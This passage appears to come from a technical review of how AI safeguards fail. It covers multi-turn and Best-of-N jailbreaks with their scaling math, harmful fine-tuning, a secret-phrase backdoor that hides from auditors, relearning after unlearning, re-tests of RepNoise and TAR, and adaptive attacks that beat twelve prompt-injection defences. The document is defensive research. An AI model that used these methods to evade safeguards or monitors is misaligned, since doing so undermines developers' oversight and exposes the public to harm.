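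Crescendo's results for particular models are out of date, but the general problem has continued. For a 2026 report, Cisco, which sells network and security products, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, xAI and others in conversations of several turns. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its researchers used methods such as role-play and rewording a request after a refusal, and no model resisted completely. Grok, the xAI model, became much more vulnerable when its reasoning mode was on. The magazine's account gives no success rates, so a model that did not resist completely could have failed in one conversation in a thousand or in half of them.

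*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, contains 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks an agent run by another. The attacking model reads each reply and changes its approach, for up to 15 rounds. When Jain and colleagues counted only the first attacking message, the attack success rate was 0–1%. Over 15 rounds, it was 8.3–19.0%, depending on the defending model. The attacks also had little in common with those in existing benchmarks, so a static test set would probably have missed many of them.

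It's tempting to conclude that adapting to the replies is what made the difference. But the attacker also got 15 tries instead of one. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 tries would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 14%

which is right in the middle of the reported range. This doesn't show that adapting is useless. Scenarios differ in difficulty, and repeated tries gain less when the successes come from a few easy scenarios. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to compare 15 adaptive rounds with 15 tries by an attacker who never sees the replies.

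Another reason not to read this benchmark as a measurement of Crescendo is that the defending model has no memory of previous rounds, so nothing it said earlier can draw it into saying more. The benchmark measures how well an attacker learns from failure, which matters in practice because attackers can open a new chat whenever they like. A filter that reads whole conversations would not help much, because each conversation contains only one attempt. The developer would have to connect attempts across conversations.

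Jain and colleagues also found that an overall score can hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall scores, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but on one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for Opus runs from 36% to 80%, but it does not overlap the intervals for the other two models. Pooling the attacks of three different models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best single attacker, so a developer who tests with only one attacking model may miss more than half of what a mixed group would find.

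### Repeated sampling

A simple way to defeat a safeguard is to ask repeatedly. In Best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues' version of this attack, a program makes small random changes to a request, such as to its capital letters, and sends it to the model. It repeats this until the model gives a harmful answer or the program has made *N* attempts. The attack needs only black-box access, and it doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

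Hughes and colleagues tested the attack on 159 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if at least one try produced information relevant to the harmful goal, even if it was incomplete, and people checked every answer that the automatic judge had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one request (0.6%) when asked once with no changes. With 100 altered tries per request the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its optional safety filter switched off, went from 0% to 50%. A run with 100 tries on GPT-4o cost only $9 and reached 50%.

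If each try at a given request works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is 63% for 1,000 tries and 99.3% for 5,000. A refusal rate of 99.9% therefore gives little protection against a program that can repeat the request thousands of times.

Across a set of requests, the average success rate rises much more slowly than this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain that attacks soon succeed on the easy requests, and further progress depends on the hard ones. Suppose one try works with probability 10% on one request, 0.1% on a second and 0.001% on a third, which averages 3.4%. If all three requests had that average probability, the success rate after 100 tries would be 97%. But 100 tries are nearly certain to succeed on the first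 request, and have a 10% chance on the second and a 0.1% chance on the third, so the average is only 37%. After 10,000 tries, success on the second request is also nearly certain, but the chance on the third is still only 10%, and the average is 70%.

With many requests spread over a wide range of difficulty, the result is close to a power law. Hughes and colleagues fitted

−log(ASR) = *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

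where ASR is the attack success rate. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, imply that *a* is about 3.2 and *b* about 0.28. For 1,000 tries the formula then gives 3.2 × 1,000^(−0.28) ≈ 0.46, and a success rate of e^(−0.46), or 63%. It shouldn't be used for very small *N*. At one try it gives 4%, well above the 0.6% that Hughes and colleagues measured for the unaltered request, and they left the first few points out of their own fit.

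Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation against the Best-of-N data. On each request, the success rate rose as the simple formula predicts. Llama 3 8B was the only model that did not follow a power law, and its success rate rose faster. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of tries, so it had no very hard requests to slow the rise in its average.

The formula is useful because a tester can make a few tries and estimate what many would do. Using results from 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate at 10,000 for text with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, went from 100 tries to 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives 1.25 instead of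 1.66.)

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations did worse on the first try than a more sophisticated attack called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks attacks by a single try could therefore defend against the wrong one.

Biroli (2026) disputes the power law in *Escaping Alignment*, arguing that the exponent *b* changes as *N* grows. In his model, very hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so an attacker who makes many tries succeeds more often than the formula predicts. His evidence is limited to five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and most of it comes from adding white-box noise to the model's internal representation of the text instead of changing the text itself. But Hughes and colleagues noticed something similar, since their forecasts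 were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates. If a power-law forecast is wrong, it therefore probably underestimates the attacker's success. Until someone settles this, a forecast for ten times the tested number of tries is reasonable, but a forecast for a thousand times is mostly a guess.

Attackers can also combine methods. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Best-of-N alone needed about 6,000 tries to reach a 74% success rate. When Hughes and colleagues put a many-shot prompt before each request, it reached the same rate in 274 tries. The many-shot prompt alone had succeeded only 6.3% of the time, so a tester might have dismissed it as weak. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), which pads harmful requests with harmless text, found that an attacker with a large computing budget gains more from longer prompts than from extra tries.

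The first defences reduced the success of Best-of-N, but not by enough. Circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful, held the success rate to 52% on a Llama 3 8B model, compared with 94% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B without them. A company that runs its own model can also detect and block accounts that send thousands of slightly different versions of a request that the model keeps refusing. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time. This makes them poorly suited to sharing among attackers, but the attack can still do harm because someone who wants a set of instructions needs to receive them only once.

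The Best-of-N figures date from December 2024, and the models tested have since been replaced. Newer models may have a much lower *p* on each try, which would raise the number of tries an attacker needs. Developers should report that number along with the success rate.

### New weaknesses and extra effort

Researchers can test whether an attack exploits a new weakness or only applies more effort to an old one by giving an older attack the same number of evaluations. When Zou and colleagues did this on Llama 2, AutoPrompt succeeded 35% of the time and their new search 84%, so the gain came from the method. The attack's transfer to other models was new in a stronger sense, because it gave black-box attackers most of the benefit of a white-box search.

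The same comparison shows that Best-of-N works partly because it alters the requests, not only because it makes many attempts. As a control, Hughes and colleagues repeated the unaltered requests 500 times. On GPT-4o, the altered requests reached a 56% success rate, 22 times the rate for plain repetition, which was about 2.5%. The random changes therefore exposed a weakness in which trivial differences in spelling and capitals can decide whether a model refuses. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the altered requests reached 68%, only 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition. Repetition alone must have reached about 19% there, up from 0.6% for a single try, so it explains much more of the result than it does on GPT-4o.

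Many-shot jailbreaking extended an attack that researchers already knew. For requests that need long examples, the older tests were sound for the models of the time, but their results went out of date when developers lengthened the context window. For the yes-or-no questions, a 4,096-token window could already hold enough examples for the attack to work, but the tests used too few. Single-message tests also leave out attacks that take place over a real conversation, such as Crescendo. Extra effort would explain the results from *Adaptive Adversaries* about as well as a new attack method would.

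Developers could have predicted some of these results. The 0.6% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accurate for a single try, and a developer who had made 100 tries could have forecast fairly well how the rate would rise with more. The trend in many-shot attacks was also measurable at small scale using log probabilities. But testing handwritten jailbreaks, however many, would not have shown that a string optimised on Vicuna would work on GPT-4.

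## Experiments that removed safeguards by retraining the model

The attacks described so far change only the model's input, but some attackers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples, and companies routinely use it to adapt a model to their own work. It is called harmful fine-tuning when it weakens or removes the model's safeguards, whether or not anyone intended that. Ten examples can be enough to undo refusal training. Researchers have built defences meant to survive retraining, but two prominent ones failed when another group reran the original tests with small changes.

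### Why earlier test results stop applying

A model's answer depends on its input *x* and its weights θ. A tester keeps θ fixed and tries many inputs. If 500 attempts all fail, the 0.6% bound from the first section applies to those weights only. Fine-tuning replaces θ with θ + Δθ, where the training program looks for the change Δθ that minimises

the sum over all examples of −log *p*(answer | request; θ + Δθ)

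Retraining a model on example answers makes it more likely to give similar answers, whatever they are. A company can use this to teach a model its product catalogue, and an attacker can use the same method with examples of a model complying with harmful requests to make compliance more likely. The earlier test results came from the original model, which the attacker no longer uses.

Anyone who downloads a model with open weights, or steals the weights of a closed one, can retrain it on their own computers, where the developer can neither see nor stop them. Customers of a fine-tuning service have less freedom. They upload examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model that they can query. They never see the weights and control little besides the examples. The company can screen those examples and test the finished model.

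### Ten examples for twenty cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo through a service that OpenAI had recently opened, and Llama-2-7b-Chat using the weights that Meta had published. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

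| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

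(The starting rates differ because each set of examples came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 on them took only five updates to the weights. By comparison, developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training. None of the ten examples appeared among the test requests, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

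The last two rows of the table show that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when no one intends an attack. Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful, yet training on them made both models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers suggest that new training may erase the effects of earlier safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. Larger updates to the weights generally weakened the safeguards more. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren could therefore weaken its safeguards without noticing, especially if it relies on the developer's tests of the original model.

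Both models are now obsolete, but the experiment still shows that evidence of robustness can fail in different ways. The evidence for GPT-3.5 Turbo became outdated when OpenAI let customers retrain it. Llama 2 was released with open weights, which users could retrain, so a test of its answers alone was incomplete from the start.

### Checks on fine-tuning services

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the training examples, mix in examples of its own, or test the finished model. Qi and colleagues tried all three in 2023 and found a weakness in each.

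OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 harmful answers, and the check built into the fine-tuning service flagged none. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples when the researchers used it as a judge, so better screening was possible. But neither GPT-4 nor any of the other tools flagged the ten obedience examples. Mixing 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples reduced the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.

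Testing the finished model can also give a false result. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a secret phrase and to refuse those that didn't. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% on test requests without the phrase, close to the original model's rate, but rose to 63.3% when the phrase was added. An auditor who didn't know the phrase could run thousands of requests and conclude that the retrained model was nearly as safe as the original.

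Companies improved their screening of fine-tuning data after 2023. But in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that customers could use fine-tuning services to remove the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI screened the training data, as did Amazon, which hosted the Anthropic model, but Google's service did not.

*Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI was rejecting an entire job if its filter flagged a single example, and was also auditing models after training. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes a more thorough check, in which an AI agent examines the training examples and compares the model before and after training, before the customer can use the retrained model. Reading the examples gives the agent a chance of finding a secret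 phrase. The check also has to let legitimate customers through, so it can't reject everything that looks slightly odd.

OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The page gives no reason, so the closure may be unrelated to safety. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other companies may also continue to offer the same access. In February 2026 a Microsoft employee, davevoutila (2026), wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could keep fine-tuning those two OpenAI models through Microsoft.

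### Unlearning and relearning

Refusal training may leave dangerous knowledge in a model. Machine unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge after the model's main training. A developer collects a forget set, such as technical texts relevant to biological weapons, and a retain set of material the model should still know. The developer then changes the weights so that the model does badly on the forget set and well on the retain set.

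Researchers often measure unlearning with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to the dangerous material rather than the material itself. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A model that scored 70% before unlearning and 30% afterwards seems to have lost nearly all the knowledge tested.

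But a low score could also mean that the knowledge is still in the weights and the model no longer uses it. Retraining the model on the forget set and testing it again doesn't show which is true, because the model might have learned the facts afresh. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) divided facts that a model should have unlearned into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess the second from the first. They then retrained the model on the first group and asked it about the second. If the model answers correctly, the information must still have been in its weights, since the retraining didn't supply it.

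The retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning, so the methods Deeb and Roger tested had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Deeb and Roger also found a likely flaw in some tests that gave more favourable results. In these tests, researchers teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them. Unlearning seems to work better on such facts than on those a model learned in its main training, which are the ones that matter for safety.

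Łucki and colleagues also recovered supposedly deleted knowledge in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). The weak test is still used despite these results. According to *K-Bench* (September 2026), unlearning methods that change the weights still rely on the assumption that questions and answers reveal whatever knowledge remains. *K-Bench* adds that other methods, which intervene only while the model is running, may suppress the output and leave the underlying representation intact.

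### Training a model to resist retraining

Two defences from 2024 were designed to make the recovery difficult. Developers apply both before releasing the model, because they can't protect it once someone else has the weights.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that safety training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into a list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers use to predict what comes next. Their method, RepNoise, tries to make the representations of harmful text useless by training the model to minimise

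(loss on harmless text) + α · (distance between harmful representations and random noise) − β · (loss on harmful text)

The first term keeps the model useful. The second pushes its representations of harmful text towards random numbers at every layer, and the third makes it bad at predicting such text. The constants α and β set how much each term counts. If the method works, the representations contain little information that an attacker could use to retrain the model for harmful purposes.

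RepNoise's developers tested the defence by retraining Llama-2-7b-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. A classifier scored the model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Without the defence, retraining raised the average score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the average never exceeded 0.13. The developers acknowledged that higher learning rates could still break the defence.

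Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took adversarial training, which had held up best among the image-classifier defences, and applied it to weights. Their method, TAR, simulates an attacker who retrains the model and adjusts the starting weights so that the retraining fails:

choose θ to minimise λ₁ · average over attacks of [ *L*(θ after the attack) ] + λ₂ · (loss on material to retain)

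For dangerous knowledge, *L* is low when the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about the next word of a dangerous text. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance resistance against usefulness. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps (updates to the weights), and TAR repeats the outer adjustment 750 times.

The choice of *L* mattered. An older approach maximized the attacker's training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead held back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

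In a later version of their paper, the undefended Llama 3 8B model scored 70.5% on biosecurity questions. An unlearning method called RMU cut this to 31.2%, but retraining brought the score back to 64.9%, averaged over 26 attacks. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% after them. However, TAR substantially reduced accuracy on other subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model and 84.8% for one with circuit breakers.

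An average over attacks is a poor measure of security because an attacker can pick the attack that works best. For example, twenty-two attacks that leave the model at 30% and four that restore it to 65% would average 35.4%, almost exactly the reported figure. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some learning rates and against methods that train only a small set of added weights.

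### The durability study

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested both defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The group included Nicholas Carlini and four researchers from the 2023 fine-tuning study. They chose these defences partly because the original papers had clear criteria for failure, and they mostly used attacks that the defences were claimed to resist. TAR had been tested against 28 attacks and was claimed at the time to resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

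To test the RepNoise defense, Qi, Wei and colleagues used the designers' own model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code always presented the examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

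Results for TAR also varied between runs. Its designers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that a third brought accuracy on biosecurity questions back to about 45%. Over five new runs, each of the three attacks raised accuracy above 60% at least once. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the designers had measured correctly but had got a favourable result by chance.

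An attacker can retrain a model several times and keep the best result, just as they can try many prompts in a jailbreak. If an attack removes a safeguard in 40% of runs, a single test has a 60% chance of missing the weakness, but an attacker who runs it five times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Averaging the five runs would understate the attacker's best result.

The researchers then replaced the designers' custom training code with a widely used public trainer, keeping the same data and main settings. The attacks generally became more reliable, and against RepNoise they worked as well as they did on the undefended model. A tester who writes a custom trainer may therefore mistake its quirks for the strength of the defence.

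Qi, Wei and colleagues also worked out why some of the attacks on TAR had failed. During the first few steps of retraining, the gradients became extremely large and the attacker's loss shot up. They suspected that these early updates were wrecking the model, and that smaller ones would not. Training commonly begins with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. One of the original attacks had a warm-up of 30 steps. They extended it to 100, so that after ten steps the learning rate had reached a tenth of its full value instead of a third, and then lowered the rate gradually towards the end of training. The early spike in the loss largely disappeared and the attack succeeded consistently. It also worked with biology text from the retain set, which TAR was never intended to make the model forget.

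TAR had partly made the attacker's training unstable without removing what the attacker was looking for, much as the image-classifier defences had hidden their gradients. Its designers had rejected the older objective because it resisted only the first few steps of an attacker's training, but their replacement had a related weakness.

The first public TAR model failed even without retraining. It scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard test, which presents each question as plain text and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format, the model tended to answer in full sentences. GPT-4o or a person then worked out which option each answer meant, and the score rose above 45%. The designers had meanwhile found that biology texts had contaminated their retain set, and they released a corrected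 model that no longer had this problem.

But the safeguard had side effects that would make it hard to use even if it worked. The corrected model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests (32.2% on one benchmark, up from 22.2%), perhaps because training it to forget biology had damaged its refusal training.

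The later version of the TAR paper, which cites the durability study, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit. The re-test's 1,000-step attacks fall well within the original claim but exceed the 500-step example, so they don't refute the revised claim as directly. Qi, Wei and colleagues would probably approve of the narrower wording, since they recommend that designers of AI safeguards state their limits the way safe ratings do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that an expert with a limited set of common tools failed to get into the safe for 15 minutes.

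### Results from 2025 and 2026

Defences of this kind have kept failing. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why they erode when an attacker continues training the model. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that safeguards trained into models before release may share limits against adaptive attacks. Defences are also hard to compare because researchers test them with different attacks, threat models and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to address this by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks.

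Resistance to retraining is also less useful if the attacker has an easier option. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that attackers could get past recent defences without any training, by editing the model's internal mechanism for refusing or by writing the start of its answer for it. Both attacks work because the defended models still contain harmful knowledge from their main training. The paper proposes a partial fix, which is to include the refusal-editing attack in safety training. This fix will need the same kind of independent re-test as RepNoise and TAR. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, argues more generally that attackers who run a model on their own computer may never need to retrain it, so a test limited to retraining is incomplete.

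These results suggest keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns. An attacker then can't recover hidden knowledge by retraining and has to teach it to the model, which requires having the right texts and paying for a longer training run. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining, twice as many as originally claimed for TAR and ten times as many as the re-test needed to break it. Steps are only a rough unit for comparing defences, because the computation each one takes depends on the size of the model and the number of examples in the step.

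A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that those 10,000 steps cost only about $200, or two cents each. The models were small, but if the cost per step rises in proportion to model size, the same attack on a model 100 times larger would cost about $20,000, which a well-funded group could easily afford. The number of steps needed may also change with model size, but the post's author knows of no rigorous study of how. Filtering has another limit that retraining would not reveal. An attacker who already has the filtered-out material can put it in the prompt, and a capable model may be able to use it there.

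When OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that attackers would retrain them and measured how dangerous the retrained models could be. A month earlier, Murphy and colleagues had called for this sort of test before the release of any model that outsiders can fine-tune. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) had found little public sign that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

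OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that the retrained versions did not reach "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's risk framework, in biological and chemical risks or in cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that they were also less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss-120b with other open-weight models and found that on most biology tests at least one of them already scored about as well.

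The model card describes the training budget as "robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack". This can't be compared directly with 10,000 steps or $200, but few attackers would have had better tools or more expertise at the time. The conclusion depends on OpenAI having drawn out nearly all the capability an attacker could, and OpenAI was judging its own work. It doesn't depend on any safeguard holding, so a new jailbreak or a longer warm-up wouldn't overturn it. But better training methods or new data could later take gpt-oss further than OpenAI did in 2025. Developers can repeat the test as methods improve, but they can't withdraw weights they have already released.

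## Re-tests of published defences for language models

RepNoise and TAR, the defences against retraining, looked much weaker when other researchers repeated their tests with small changes. Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have also done badly in re-tests. In the main one, *The Attacker Moves Second* (first released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including Meta SecAlign, and got past all of them, most in over 90% of cases. They believed that adaptive testing of language-model defences had become worse than it was for image classifiers ten years earlier. Designers mostly reused old attack prompts or ran general-purpose attacks without adapting them to the defence.

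### Twelve defences in four groups

Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows it. RPO is meant to stop jailbreaks by adding a string that a program has optimised to make the model refuse.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks or harmful text. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks, and the other two defend against prompt injection.

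Four of the defences are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Each is a separate classifier meant to detect attacks. Model Armor is proprietary, while the others are small models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the untrusted material.

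Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads anything untrusted. The study's attacks would certainly have failed against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios, so the study doesn't show that every defence fails.

### How the attacks worked

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each came to working, selects the best, and uses them to update how it generates new ones. The score has to measure partial progress, because if it records only success or failure, the attacker learns nothing from a near miss and the search becomes random guessing.

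The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- The gradient attack is the white-box suffix search of 2023. They used it only on RPO, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes an input, sees the reply and the score, and tries again, with five tries to a session and 32 sessions per case. Training then adjusts the attacking model's own weights towards whatever scored well. This model also got to read the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
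- The evolutionary search keeps a pool of past attempts and asks a language model to write variations on them. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10.
- The last method used people, who entered an online contest.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack method they thought most likely to succeed. None of the methods was fundamentally new, and every strategy they noticed in the successful attacks from the search was already in the literature or on the internet.

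### Results

The table covers nine of the twelve defences. On AgentDojo, a case again counts as a success for the attack if any of up to 800 queries succeeds. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate is the share of requests that get an answer a classifier labels harmful. The AgentDojo rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. The earlier rates for the Gemini rows come from Nasr and colleagues' run of a fixed attack template. The earlier rates for Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers come from the defences' designers.

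| Defence | Test set | Earlier rate | Adaptive rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | AgentDojo | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | AgentDojo | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% | 39% |
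| MELON | AgentDojo | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Meta SecAlign | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | 3.8% | 100% | not given |

RPO also failed on HarmBench, where the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Against StruQ, the attacker had to make the model print a set phrase instead of its answer, and always succeeded. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do a different task. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

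PIGuard was the most robust of the filters. The search succeeded against it 71% of the time on Gemini and between 49% and 64% of the time on three other models. But with PIGuard, Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will also block some attacks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

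The paper's claim about the prompting defences goes further than its results support. It reports static attack success rates "as low as 1%" for these defences, against more than 95% for the search attack. The 1% matches its result for Spotlighting combined with Meta SecAlign, but Meta SecAlign alone let through only 5% of static attacks. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the static rate from 30% to 28%, so it had almost no benefit there even against the weaker attacks.

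They also say that prompting defences add no robustness. On GPT-5 Mini, however, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. That gap is too large for the choice of 80 cases to explain, although results vary a lot between search runs. They expect a bigger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

### The human contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text to plant in the agent's reading material, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and then learned whether the attack had worked. They didn't know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defence. Even so, they beat every challenge. (The detailed tables show 0.0% for three pairings of a defence and a model. Successes there may have been too rare to show after rounding.)

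The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one contestant succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the contestants, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hires a few testers is therefore unlikely to find everything that a crowd would.

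The contest's success rates also can't be used to measure how much each defence helped. Contestants succeeded with 23.8% of their submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash with PromptGuard, but only 9.3% of those against the model without it. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model weaker. The contest gave more points for shorter attacks, so contestants who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of it, each of which counted as another success.

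### Circuit Breakers, 2024 to 2025

Circuit Breakers had the most ambitious claim of the twelve. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that training a model against particular attacks often fails to protect it from new ones. They wanted to disable whatever happens inside the model when it produces harmful text, since a harmful answer should need much the same internal representations whichever prompt brought it about. Their training minimises

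*c*₁ · max(0, cos(new, old)) on harmful text + *c*₂ · ‖new − old‖ on harmless text

Here "old" and "new" are the model's representations before and after the training, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the weights of the two terms. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes the new representations of harmful text until they are at right angles to the old ones, which should leave the model unable to continue. The second term keeps the representations of harmless text as they were.

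Training can change only the representations that its examples activate, which is the weak point in the argument. If an attacker can get a harmful answer through representations that the examples missed, the training has not disconnected those representations from harmful output. Zou, Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends largely on how well the training data covers the harmful processes.

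The circuit breakers paper reported an average attack success rate against Llama 3 8B on HarmBench of 3.8%, down from 38.1% with ordinary refusal training. Cygnet, a version that combined the method with other controls, averaged 0.8%. The paper described the method as "highly robust against adversarial attacks". Like TAR's figure, the 3.8% is an average over attacks, and one of its ten test conditions is the plain request with no attack, so it understates how often the strongest attacks succeeded. The most successful attack, which changes the model's internal input, reached 9.6%, and the best attack using ordinary text reached 7.5%.

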